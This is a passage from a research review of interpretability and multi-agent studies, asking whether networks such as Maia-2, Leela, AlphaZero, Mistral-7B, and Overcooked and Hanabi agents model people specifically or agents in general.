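where Z is the label. The covariance, cov, measures how much X and Z vary together, and the variance, var, measures how much Z varies. Suppose half the scenes show people and a certain activation averages 3 for people and 1 for other agents. The formula subtracts 1 in scenes with people and adds 1 in the others, so both averages become 2. The usual version works without labels once researchers have fitted it. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains, it removes at most one direction for a label with two values, after rescaling the activations.

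This small change can leave much of the information about the label intact. Suppose the activation averages 3 for people and 1 for other agents when the door is jammed, but 1 for people and 3 for others when it is open. If the two cases are equally common, the overall averages are already equal and the formula changes nothing. A later layer that combines this activation with information about the door can still distinguish people from other agents. Erasure could also remove information about buildings if most of the people in the training scenes were indoors. Even perfect erasure removes only the information that this agent is a person. The knowledge of how people behave may remain in the network's weights with nothing to activate it. If predictions about people become generic after erasure, the network uses the label, but researchers still have to find the knowledge.

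To steer a network, researchers add a direction to its activations at a chosen strength. They could take the average difference in activations between scenes with people and scenes with robots, add it to the activations for a new scene with a robot, and see whether the network predicts a second try at the door. Researchers have steered Maia-2, a chess network trained on human games. Success shows that the direction can change the prediction, but not that the network normally uses it.

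Steering too strongly can also produce an apparent success. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that plans and runs experiments on other models. The system steered Evo2, which generates DNA, toward proteins with more alpha helix, a spiral structure. The predicted share of alpha helix rose from 43.8% to 56.6%, compared with 43.2% when steering a random feature. Stronger steering raised the share further, but far fewer of the sequences still contained a valid protein-coding stretch. Similarly, a strongly steered network might predict a glance over the shoulder in every scene, including the one with the balloon.

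### Belief tracking in language models

The closest existing experiments concern beliefs. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used stories such as one where a coworker swaps a barista's oat milk for almond milk, and the barista may or may not notice. Linear probes could decode what was true from many attention heads in the language model Mistral-7B, but they could decode what the character believed much better than chance from only a small group of heads in the middle layers. The best of these averaged 78% accuracy over repeated tests.

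The researchers then steered 16 heads toward the combination "the character believes this, and it is false".

| Model and intervention | Correct when the belief is true | Correct when the belief is false | Correct on both versions of a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, none | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, random directions | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B, belief direction | 85% | 66% | 58% |
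| DeepSeek-7B, none | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, belief direction | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Steering made Mistral better at telling the two versions apart. In DeepSeek, the share of stories with both answers right hardly changed, so steering may mostly have made the model more likely to say that a character was mistaken. Mistral's score on a broad knowledge test stayed almost the same, at 57.7% compared with 57.5%, so general damage or improvement is an unlikely explanation.

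In the published examples, the question is always what a person believes. Animals appear only as the cause of a mishap, as when a monkey eats a farmer's mangoes, a cat crushes a chef's tomatoes or an octopus opens a pearl diver's oyster.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes more of the mechanism in Llama-3-70B and reports similar results in two other models. In its stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink. In one story, the first character's drink is beer, the second's is coffee, and the right answer is coffee. A second story reverses the order of the characters and uses new drinks, so that its answer, tea, comes first. The researchers copied the activations at the last word of the prompt from the second story into the first. Copying them after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea", as one would expect if the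 answer itself had been copied. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 changed it to "beer", which was not the answer to either story. The activations in these layers evidently represented something like "the drink that came first", which the model then looked up in the first story.

Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback. The model labels characters, containers and drinks by their order, stores these labels together, and uses them later to find the answer. The effect appeared whether they copied full vectors or only a subspace, so the misleading diagonal direction probably doesn't explain it. They tested 80 cases, all of which the model had answered correctly without intervention.

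This mechanism isn't specific to people, and most of it isn't specific to agents. The same labels could track which timetable lists which departure. The part closest to a general agent model handles sentences saying that one character can see another's actions. When the researchers copied activations from a story with such a sentence into one where the characters could not see each other, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to what the character would have seen. A network would also need this rule to model a dog or a robot with a camera, but the experiment included neither.

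### Are there units for theory of mind?

AlKhamissi and colleagues used a method from brain imaging to look for units, or single activation values, that specialise in theory of mind. They compared a language model's activations on stories about false beliefs and stories about outdated photographs, selected the units that differed most, and set them to zero. The same approach had found units that matter for language, but the results for theory of mind were mixed.

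*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on 11 language models, using ten stories of each kind. Removing the top 1% of units did not harm performance on theory-of-mind tests significantly more than removing random units. On all three tests, removing units selected with arithmetic problems did more harm than removing those selected with false-belief stories. This is strong evidence against that particular selection method, though with so few stories the units may have responded to incidental details.

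In *On Emergent Social World Models*, which used 1,400 stories and 20 models, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) found that removing the selected units did lower theory-of-mind performance, by 0.25 on the scale of their statistical model. But this was only 0.06 more than removing the same number of units that hardly distinguished the two kinds of story, so most of the harm was not specific to the selected units. In follow-up tests on some of the models, removing the units also harmed entity tracking, the ability to follow what happens to objects in a text. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) likewise found that disturbing the weights most important for theory of mind affects a model's ability to locate information in a text and understand language. These results fit well with the lookbacks. The parts of a model that seem to be for understanding minds may largely keep track of who and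 what is where.

Two newer studies found clearer separations. The AI system that Wang and colleagues describe gave the small language model Pythia-1B sentences saying that someone holds a false belief, then asked either what that person believes or what is true. Removing one attention head lowered accuracy on beliefs from 0.86 to 0.34 and accuracy on the truth only from 0.78 to 0.71. Removing three others lowered accuracy on the truth from 0.78 to 0.21 and raised accuracy on beliefs to 1.00. Ordinary text prediction barely got worse. This is a double dissociation, and if the small fall in accuracy on the truth is real, it is also a reversed association. But the first head may just copy what the text states, and the other three may recall facts from training. In that case, a sentence about an outdated brochure, which has no beliefs, could show the same pattern.

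Han and colleagues compared social reasoning with physical reasoning, formal reasoning and language in six large models. For each of 46 tasks, they estimated which 0.1% of neurons mattered most, then gave those neurons the values they had for a slightly different question. Changing the neurons from a social task lowered accuracy by 7.9 points on other social tasks and by 2.0 on tasks of other kinds. Changing those from a physical task lowered it by 16.0 points on other physical tasks and by 4.1 on tasks of other kinds. GPT-2, an old model that can't solve the reasoning tasks, showed no separation between the kinds of reasoning, so shared vocabulary alone is unlikely to explain the separation in the other models.

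This is the best evidence so far that networks separate knowledge of physics from knowledge of people or agents. However, the social effect is fairly small, and the figure of 2.0 is an average. Under Salomone and colleagues' rule, the effect would count as selective only if no other kind of task lost more than about 2.6 points. The study also groups social tasks together. The social example in its main text is about whether someone will feel anger or gratitude, and answering it could depend on a general agent model, human-specific knowledge or both.

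### The missing comparison

In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to rate how much of a mind different kinds of entities have, on a scale from 0 to 10. An intervention that counteracts part of safety training raised the ratings by 2.1 points for technology such as robots, 1.6 for animals and 0.7 for people. Performance on theory-of-mind tests did not change significantly, though it fell by about 4 points on one test.

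The models evidently treat people differently from other entities when they rate minds, but rating how strongly a cheetah feels emotions is different from predicting where it will go. The theory-of-mind tests did not compare kinds of agent, and no intervention in the study worsened performance on those tests while leaving the ratings intact.

None of these studies reports an intervention on a network's predictions for matched people, animals and robots. The evidence therefore can't distinguish the shared-model, separate-model and human-template hypotheses, even for false beliefs, which researchers have studied most. It is even less informative about human signatures such as loss aversion, since a false belief can mislead any agent.

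A first test would need only small changes to the stories Zhu and colleagues used. A monkey could leave mangoes on a branch, and a farmer could pick them while it is away. Researchers would then steer the network along the belief direction learned from stories about people and ask where the monkey will look. If steering changes answers about the farmer but not the monkey, the network probably represents their beliefs differently. If it improves answers about both equally, the network could have a shared model of agents or a human template that it applies to animals. To tell which, researchers would have to remove the components that matter only for animals and see whether the network starts to predict that the monkey will be embarrassed by its mistake.

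## Chess and Go networks trained by self-play and on human games

Stories about farmers and monkeys are hard to match because many other details change along with the character. Board games avoid most of this problem. The same chess position can arise between two people or two programs, and researchers have trained networks on both kinds of game. The rules and the goal stay the same, so these networks form a natural experiment on what human data adds. The experiment is imperfect because most of the networks were built for other purposes and differ in more than their data.

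### Predicting the moves people play

Chess players have ratings that rise when they win and fall when they lose. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about three-quarters of the time. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) used games from the website Lichess to train nine networks, called Maia, to predict a person's next move. Each network learned from 12 million games between players in one narrow rating band, and the bands ranged from 1100 to 1900.

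They then took about 500,000 new positions from each band and counted how often a program chose the same move as the person. Maia matched between 46% and 53% of moves. Each version was most accurate near the band it had trained on, usually one band higher. The best version of Leela, the self-play engine, matched 46%. The best version of Stockfish, which uses evaluation rules written by human experts, matched 41%. Leela's accuracy varied little with the players' skill. One version matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

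Later tests that included stronger players produced different results for Leela. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with a single network that takes both players' ratings as inputs, and compared it with the older programs.

| Program | Players rated up to 1600 | 1600 to 2000 | Over 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, search depth 15 | 36.9% | 39.8% | 44.6% |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 40.0% | 44.3% | 47.8% |
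| Maia trained on players rated 1100 | 51.5% | 49.1% | 45.9% |
| Maia trained on players rated 1900 | 48.5% | 52.3% | 53.2% |
| Maia-2 | 51.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |

The two engines predict stronger players better, as one would expect from a general model of a chess player, because the engines look for the best move and strong players are more likely to play it. The Maia model trained on weak players gets less accurate as ratings rise, because the mistakes it learned to expect become rarer. It predicts players rated over 2000 less well than Leela does, although Leela learned from no human games. Training on human games can therefore make predictions about people worse if the games come from players of a different skill level.

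Weakening a chess engine doesn't make it play much more like a weak person. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg limited Stockfish to search depths from 1 to 15 and found that the strongest versions best predicted the moves of players at almost every level. They also tested early versions of Leela, which had not yet learned to play well, and the weakest never matched more than about 26% of players' moves. All these programs are limited agents, so their poor results suggest that Maia has learned something about human mistakes that doesn't follow from a short search or too little training. A program that overlooks things more as people do, like the planning model that van Opheusden and colleagues fitted to human play, would be a stricter baseline.

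Noise doesn't explain Maia's lead either, because adding it to Leela with the noisy-rationality formula would not change the move Leela ranks first. Maia matches seven more moves in every hundred than Leela does, so it must have learned which mistakes people make or which of several good moves they prefer. It has probably learned some of both, since its lead was about the same in positions with one good move as in positions with several, and it was also better at predicting serious mistakes. Letting Maia look ahead before choosing a move lowered its match rate by 5 to 10 points, so comparing a self-play network that searches with a human-trained network that doesn't will exaggerate the effect of human data.

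In the 2020 tests, the strongest Leela chose the same move as the Maia trained on players rated 1900 in 63% of positions, but agreed with the deepest Stockfish in only 47%. By this measure, Leela, which learned without human games, is more similar to Maia, which learned from them, than to Stockfish. Leela and Maia have similar designs, which may account for some of the agreement.

Maia-3, a newer network, matches 57.1% of players' moves. Monroe and colleagues measured this on a different set of positions, from faster games, where Maia-2 scores 52.0%. The previous best program reached 55.9%, but it used search and had more than four times as many parameters. Maia-3's accuracy improved most for very strong players. Their moves are hard to predict mainly because the moves are sophisticated, so this progress may reflect better modeling of chess more than of people. For weaker players, accuracy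 seems to level off at around 50%, probably because their play is inconsistent.

One of their smaller experiments separates the player from the position more clearly. Giving a small version of Maia-3 the seven previous positions as well as the current one raised its accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%, mostly for weaker players. The best move hardly ever depends on how a position arose, so most of the extra information is probably about the player, such as their plans or what they have already overlooked. A little could be about the position, since the current board alone doesn't show whether a player may still castle. But a dog's or a program's earlier actions also reveal its plans, so this information is useful to a general agent model too.

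The same is true of Maia-2's response to the opponent's rating. Changing that rating altered the predicted move in up to 6% of positions, compared with up to 22% for the player's own rating. People may take more risks against a weaker opponent, but so might any agent that can estimate its opponent's skill.

### Human concepts without human games

Maia predicts human moves better than Leela does, but a network doesn't need human data to develop human chess concepts. AlphaZero developed them while learning chess entirely by self-play.

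In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed AlphaZero's network for concepts that chess players use. Some came from Stockfish's evaluation rules, such as king safety and how freely the pieces can move. Another 116 were mostly more specific, such as forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once. They ran positions from human games through the network at many stages of its training and fitted linear probes at every layer. For comparison, they fitted probes to the raw board and to random numbers.

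Probes could predict many chess concepts more accurately from AlphaZero's network than from the board. After 64,000 of a million training steps, a probe on the tenth layer explained more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score for a position. Early in training, AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning depended mainly on which pieces each side had. King safety and mobility became important later.

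One of these concepts is whether the opponent is threatening checkmate on the next move. Probes could detect this threat, and their accuracy rose from layer to layer. AlphaZero's network therefore seems to compute at least some of the opponent's options and their consequences. That is part of a general agent model, but it requires no knowledge of people, since AlphaZero trained only against itself.

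Probes did poorly on several human concepts that involve pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. The usual doubts about probes also apply. McGrath and colleagues point out that changing the position is a poor way to settle these doubts, because moving one piece usually changes several concepts at once.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) provide some causal evidence in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They found directions in AlphaZero's activations for strategic themes from a standard set of chess puzzles. Strengthening a theme's direction could improve the network's performance on that theme's puzzles, and the effect was largest for the directions that best fitted new examples. AlphaZero can evidently use some of these ideas to choose moves, although it did not get them from people.

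Go allows a more direct comparison, because researchers have run the same tests on a network trained on recorded games and one trained by self-play. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, collected about 458,000 comments that volunteers wrote while reviewing other people's games. They gave each network the position each comment referred to and trained linear probes to predict whether the comment contained a particular word. The words included 30 Go terms and 60 ordinary words. In the scores below, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

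| Word in the comment | Network trained to imitate games | Network trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Pincer (an attack on a stone near a corner) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki (a standard sequence of moves) | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Ko (a repeating capture) | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Reading (working out a sequence in advance) | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Overplay (a move that is too aggressive) | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Opponents (an ordinary word) | 0.85 | 0.89 |

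The two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.97, and the self-play network did slightly better on most terms. Even "overplay", which criticises a player's judgement, was easier to predict from the self-play network. This suggests that finding a human term in a network is not a sign that the network models humans.

The correlation between the networks' scores doesn't show that they use similar concepts. A pincer is a simple pattern near a corner, and almost any network that processes the board will make it easier to detect than a vague word like "up", so networks that use different concepts could still have similar scores. A probe that predicts "opponents" well may not be detecting other agents. Tomlin and colleagues think such words are predictable because they tend to appear alongside particular Go concepts.

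The networks differed in more than their training. Only one received a partial history of the game, only one received direct information about how close stones were to capture, and the self-play network was probably much stronger. The researchers suspect that the inputs explain the difference for "ko", and mention playing strength as a possible explanation for "overplay".

Schut and colleagues also looked for ideas that AlphaZero has and people lack. They started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They took the line of play that AlphaZero's search rated best and several that it rated worse. Then they looked for a direction in the network's activations that was stronger along the best line at every step. Most of the many candidates they found were useless.

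Two filters removed most of the candidate concepts. The first kept a concept only if a weaker version of AlphaZero didn't already choose the right moves in positions that illustrate it, but could learn to from examples. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second kept a concept only if AlphaZero's activations on positions from its own games could reconstruct the concept's direction more accurately than its activations on positions from human games could. This removed 27.1% of those left. The second filter required only that a concept fit AlphaZero's games better than human games, even if the difference was small, so passing it doesn't show that a concept is absent from human games, though the concepts that passed are often described that way.

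Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. All four improved, and their combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 52. These numbers are small, the puzzles varied in difficulty, and every participant saw the solutions, so practice could explain part of the gain. The grandmasters' comments suggest that the solutions also contained something new. One called an AlphaZero plan "not natural" because it advanced a pawn that was sheltering the king.

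The concepts that passed the filters can't have come from human players, yet people could apparently learn some of them. Whether a concept has a human name depends partly on what players have noticed so far, so a name is a poor test of whether knowledge is human-specific. A fork, for example, is a fact about a position that any strong player needs to recognise. To find human-specific knowledge in a chess network, researchers have to look for facts about people, such as that players rated 1100 often miss a certain kind of fork.

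### One position, eleven skill levels

Maia-2 must contain such facts in some form, because it can predict that a beginner will blunder where an expert won't. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) asked how it does this. When the network predicts a beginner's move, it might no longer represent the threat that the beginner overlooks, or it might still represent the threat but not use it to choose the move.

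Maia-2 sorts players into 11 skill levels, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, so the researchers could show the network the same position 11 times and change only the level. They selected 1.15 million positions in which the network predicts a blunder at the lowest level, switches to the best move at some higher level and keeps predicting it at every level above that. They defined a blunder as a move that lowers the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points.

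They then trained probes for 172 concepts. Most of these concern single squares, for example whether a piece there has more attackers than defenders. The rest include forks, pins and exposed kings. The probes were right about 96% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Their accuracy hardly changed with skill level, with a standard deviation across levels of 0.57 percentage points for a typical concept. Probes trained at the highest level were about 93% accurate at the lowest. Maia-2 evidently still represents the attack on a rook when it predicts that a beginner will not move the rook.

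To find out whether this information was enough to choose a better move, the researchers retrained only the output layer, which turns the final activations into a choice of move and holds 8.2% of the network's parameters. They trained a separate output layer for each of the 71 concepts that had enough suitable positions, using the best moves as the right answers, and tested it on new positions. In another experiment, they left the weights unchanged, trained a sparse dictionary of features on Maia-2's activations, and amplified the features most closely associated with the relevant concept. For comparison, they also amplified randomly chosen features.

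| Player's rating | Maia-2 unchanged | Random features amplified | Relevant features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200 to 1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400 to 1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600 to 1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800 to 1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The table shows how often the network chose the best move. Retraining the output layer removed most of the difference between beginners and experts. At the levels where Maia-2 had not yet switched to the best move, the share of predicted moves that failed to address the relevant concept fell from 93.7% to 4.1%. A move could fail, for example, by leaving a threatened piece undefended.

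As with probes, the new output layers may have learned the chess themselves. Jiao and colleagues tested part of this by training the layers only on activations from the highest skill level. These layers still chose the best move 80.0% of the time at the lowest levels, so they had not simply memorised how to correct low-skill activations.

A new layer trained for one concept did worse on average than the original network on positions involving other concepts, at all but the lowest ratings. Jiao and colleagues take this as evidence that each layer restores the use of one concept. The same result would occur if a layer had learned to respond to its concept whether or not that concept was the most important thing on the board. Retraining an output layer on an untrained copy of Maia-2 would be a useful control.

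The steering result is smaller but easier to interpret. The experiment used Maia-2's own output layer, so that layer must already have been able to turn a stronger signal about a threat into a better move. Changing random features made almost no difference, and the probes' accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on average. The researchers had tuned the number of features and the strength of the change on other positions.

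### Does this show a general core with human adjustments?

These results fit the shared-model hypothesis if Maia-2's representation of the board is the general core and the skill level is the human adjustment. The network seems to represent the board the same way for beginners and experts, and the skill level mainly changes how it uses that representation.

However, Maia-2's design makes this result likely. The network first processes the board without information about the players. The ratings enter only in the next two blocks, where they influence what the network attends to. Each of these blocks adds to the earlier activations without replacing them. Information about an undefended rook, for example, may survive because nothing in training pushes the network to erase it. The result would be more surprising in a network that received the ratings from the start, as Maia-3 does.

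Some of what Maia-2 represents depends on the skill level. Tang and colleagues probed the network and found that Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position was easier to read at higher levels, while simpler facts, such as whether the player could capture the opponent's queen, were equally easy to read at every level. Jiao and colleagues tested only simpler facts, which a program can check from the current position, and not plans that take several moves. They don't claim to have found the only way that Maia-2 adapts to skill.

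Planning may well adapt differently to a player's rating. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that Maia-3 relies on deeper attention layers of the same network when the player's rating is higher. The paper compares this with the finding that human players plan further ahead as they improve. If the comparison is right, part of Maia-3's adjustment to rating is a limit on planning depth, which any limited agent could have.

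A larger problem with calling the adjustment human is that every player in Maia-2's training data was a person, so the experiments compare weak people with strong people, not people with other agents. A setting that makes the network give less weight to threats might work just as well for modeling a program that often misses them. To show that the adjustment is specific to people, researchers would have to find that it makes the network miss the threats that people miss and not those that equally weak programs miss. Maia's lead over weakened engines in predicting human moves suggests that these two sets of threats differ, but nobody appears to have traced the difference to particular features.

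The supposed core consists of facts about pieces and squares, so it is also not a general agent model. Chess is a poor place to look for knowledge of goals or beliefs. Both players nearly always want to win, and both see the whole board, so neither can be wrong about where a piece stands.

The closest thing to a false belief in chess is an oversight. A beginner who leaves a queen under attack from a bishop acts like someone who thinks the bishop isn't there. Maia-2 represents the attack and also predicts that the beginner will ignore it, so it seems to pass a kind of false-belief test. But it might only have learned that certain kinds of moves are common at low ratings, without representing what the player has noticed.

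A probe could help tell these possibilities apart. Researchers would collect positions with equally serious threats, some that most players rated 1100 notice and some that most miss, and train a probe to predict which are which. They would then amplify the direction the probe found. If the network represents what the player has noticed, its predictions should shift from moves that ignore the threat to any of the moves that deal with it. If it has only learned which moves are common, there may be no such direction.

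### Maia-3 and Leela-CF

The comparisons so far all mix the effect of human data with differences in playing strength, architecture and the positions that came up in training. The inputs also differ, since Maia-2 receives only the current position, while AlphaZero also receives the previous seven.

The best existing pair for reducing these problems is Maia-3 and Leela-CF, which Monroe and colleagues built on one architecture, Chessformer.

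| | Maia-3 | Leela-CF |
|---|---|---|
| Training games | Human games on Lichess, 2023 to 2025 | Leela's self-play games from 2024 |
| What it learns to predict | The move a person played | How much of its search Leela spent on each move |
| Parameters | 79 million | 191 million |
| Layers | 8 | 15 |
| Activations per square in each layer | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Positions it sees | The current one and the previous 7 | The current one and the previous 7 |
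| Other inputs | Both players' ratings | Castling rights, repetitions and similar details |

Chessformer keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. Researchers can therefore give both networks the same position and compare their activations for each square, which provides the matched data a crosscoder needs. Networks that mix information about the whole board, such as Maia-2, would be harder to align.

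The differences in size and depth remain, but the same study contains a closer match. To test their design, Monroe and colleagues trained smaller networks, including one with 5 million parameters to predict human moves and one with 4 million to play well. Both have 8 layers and 256 activations per square. They still differ in some details of design and training, and they are weaker than the full versions, but similarity matters more than strength for this question.

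Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the two networks' internal representations. The features that Monroe and colleagues labelled in an earlier version of Maia-3 describe squares and pieces, such as an enemy rook giving check or a knight that cannot move without exposing a more valuable piece, not players' habits. This isn't surprising, because even a network trained only to predict people has to represent the position before it can predict a person's move. They labelled only a small sample of 8,192 features, all from two middle layers, so features about the player could easily be elsewhere.

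A comparison of Maia-3 with Leela-CF would have to account for playing skill as well as training data. Maia-3 can predict the moves of players at any rating, so researchers could run it at several ratings and check whether a feature that Leela-CF lacks is active only when the player is weak. As in the simulated building, they would also need a reference model for limited agents. Here, that would be a network of the same design trained on games between weakened engines with about the same ratings as the human players. If a feature for overlooked threats appears only in Maia-3, researchers could remove it and check whether the network stops predicting human blunders while still finding good moves.

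## Agents that must play alongside people

Leela learned chess without human games and still plays far better than people do. This is possible because chess is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If neither side starts with an advantage, self-play can find a strategy for such a game that doesn't lose on average against any opponent, and opponents who play oddly hurt only themselves.

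Cooperation removes this protection. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, compare two small games. In the competitive game, a program chooses a branch where it expects 3 points, but gets 7 because the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, where the players share a score, the program chooses a branch where it expects 8 points, but the person's mistake leaves them with 1.

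### Which side of the corridor

Partners can fail together even when neither makes a mistake. Suppose two players walk toward each other in a corridor, and each steps to their own left or right. If both choose the same side, they pass and score 1 point. Otherwise they collide and score nothing. "Everyone keeps left" and "everyone keeps right" work equally well, and once everyone follows one, nobody gains by switching alone. Game theorists call each of these an equilibrium. The one a group uses is its convention.

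Self-play will settle on one side, but which side depends on chance events in training. A general agent model doesn't help, because both sides have the same value and the noisy-rationality formula gives each a probability of 50% at any β. If 90% of the people in the building keep right, the human residual is 0.40 (0.90 − 0.50), and more planning won't reduce it. An agent can learn the convention only from human data or human partners.

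An agent that watches its partner needs this knowledge less. Suppose it meets the same person ten times, and that person always keeps to the same side. An agent that always keeps right scores 9.0 on average. One that picks a side at random the first time and then copies the person scores 9.5, without knowing anything about people in general. One that keeps right the first time and then copies the person scores 9.9.

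### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues tested cooperation in the soup-making game Overcooked. They recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained networks to imitate the players. They then trained an agent by trial and error with one of these networks as its partner, and compared it with agents that had trained only with copies of themselves or with a small population of other agents.

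Sixty people each played with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The agent trained with a human model scored higher than both other types in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. The advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people learned to work around the self-play agents' behavior.

Some of those habits were very rigid. In one kitchen, self-play agents used only the top pot and stood waiting for its soup while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually kept to one direction of travel and repeatedly collided with the person until the person gave way. People had no preferred direction there, so the agent had no human convention to learn and only had to follow its partner.

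Carroll and colleagues recognised that the erratic behaviour of their imitation of people could explain their result. It was more erratic than a self-play agent, so training with it may prepare an agent for more situations, whether or not it resembles people. They thought this explanation unlikely, because training with a population should also have made agents more robust, but it had not helped.

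Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues made that explanation much more plausible in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). They trained 32 self-play agents from different random starts and kept an untrained, a half-trained and a finished version of each. They then trained a new agent to cooperate with all 96, a method they call Fictitious Co-Play. In a study with 114 people, the new agent delivered more soup than self-play agents, agents from an ordinary population, and an agent trained with a model that imitates people. Participants also preferred it as a partner.

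The unfinished partners turned out to be essential. The table shows average deliveries with three kinds of simulated partner.

| Partner | Trained with all three versions | Trained with finished versions only |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of people | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

One likely reason is that people stand still for much of the game, and fully trained self-play agents rarely do. An agent that has trained with clumsy partners has learned how to act when its partner isn't moving. It also divided its work between two pots about as evenly as people did, although it was trained without human data.

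The comparison put human data at some disadvantage, because the imitation learned from only half of five recorded games per kitchen. Training with varied partners also can't prepare an agent for a preference that none of them had. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a Fictitious Co-Play agent that spoils a person's plan to make tomato soup, a preference its training partners never showed. The same paper found that imitations did not cover everything people do in these kitchens either. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) attributes its own agent's success both to finding human-like conventions and to coping with a wider range of situations.

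### Hanabi

Conventions matter more in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and can exchange only a limited number of hints about colour and number. The best possible score is 25, and three mistakes reduce it to zero. Self-play agents invent private codes for these hints. Carroll and colleagues cite a case in which "red" and "yellow" came to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, a meaning no person would guess.

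In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built human-like test partners from more than 100,000 two-player games by people who use a shared set of strategies, the H-group conventions. The team released 1,858 of these games for others to learn from. The last column below converts the published prediction errors into the probability that each agent typically gave to the move a person made.

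| Training method | Human data | Average score | Probability of the human move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, which discourages private codes | No | 21.0 | 26% |
| Trial and error with an imitation of people | Yes | 19.4 | 0.002% |
| Self-play with a penalty for departing from human play | Yes | 12.8 | 38% |
| Ordinary self-play | No | 10.2 | 0.0003% |
| Imitation alone | Yes | 2.1 | 42% |

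The agent that best predicted human moves was the worst partner, probably because imitation fails in positions unlike those in its data. The best partner used no human data. The second row needs careful reading because an agent that trains with an imitation of people learns how to respond to people, not how to move like them. It could contain an accurate model of its partner and still choose moves that no person would, so comparing its moves with human ones can't detect such a model.

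With the full dataset, the same method scored 22.6, 1.6 points better than off-belief learning. The difference is a rough estimate of how much knowing the conventions helps, since the methods also differ in other ways and the test partners were networks rather than people. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) tested Hanabi agents with people. When paired with players they had not met before, agents built on human data scored higher than human experts did.

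Researchers can also give a network conventions as text. Dizdarević and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, which averaged 5.4 points on its own and 9.9 when they added a description of the H-group conventions to its instructions. The description made almost no difference in three-player games.

### Diplomacy without human data

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of a map of Europe, and they need temporary allies to make progress. In the "no-press" version, they can't talk and must show their intentions through their moves. An attack often works only if one player's order to support it exactly matches another's order to move.

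In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player, zero-sum version of Diplomacy, it averaged 78% against top human players after a correction for luck. Its results were very different in the seven-player game, where an agent as good as its rivals would average one-seventh, or 14.3%.

| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
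|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, built on human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Agent that started from human games, then used self-play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| The same agent | DORA | 3.2% |

A second agent had the same design and training method as DORA but a different random start. DORA does even worse among copies of this agent than among agents built on human games, so its trouble with human-like players is not a sign of a special weakness in modelling people. DORA has learned one of many conventions and does badly with players who use another.

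### Anchoring a planner to human play

An agent could get the conventions from people and the planning from search. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combine the two with a penalty. Their planner maximises the value of its actions minus λ times a measure of how far its choices depart from those of a network that imitates people. In the simplest case, the solution is

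P(action) ∝ P_human(action) × exp(value / λ)

where P_human is the probability that the imitation network gives to the action. A large λ keeps the agent close to human play, and a small one lets it follow the values. If the imitation network is replaced by one that gives every action the same probability, what remains is the noisy-rationality formula with β equal to 1/λ.

Suppose a puddle on the right side of the corridor makes stepping left worth 1 point more, but the probability of stepping left from habit alone is still only 10%.

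| λ | Probability of stepping left, with human habit | Probability of stepping left, without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 52% |
| 1 | 23% | 73% |
| 0.25 | 86% | 98% |

In log odds, the human part and the general part simply add up. Habit contributes −2.2 and the puddle contributes 1/λ.

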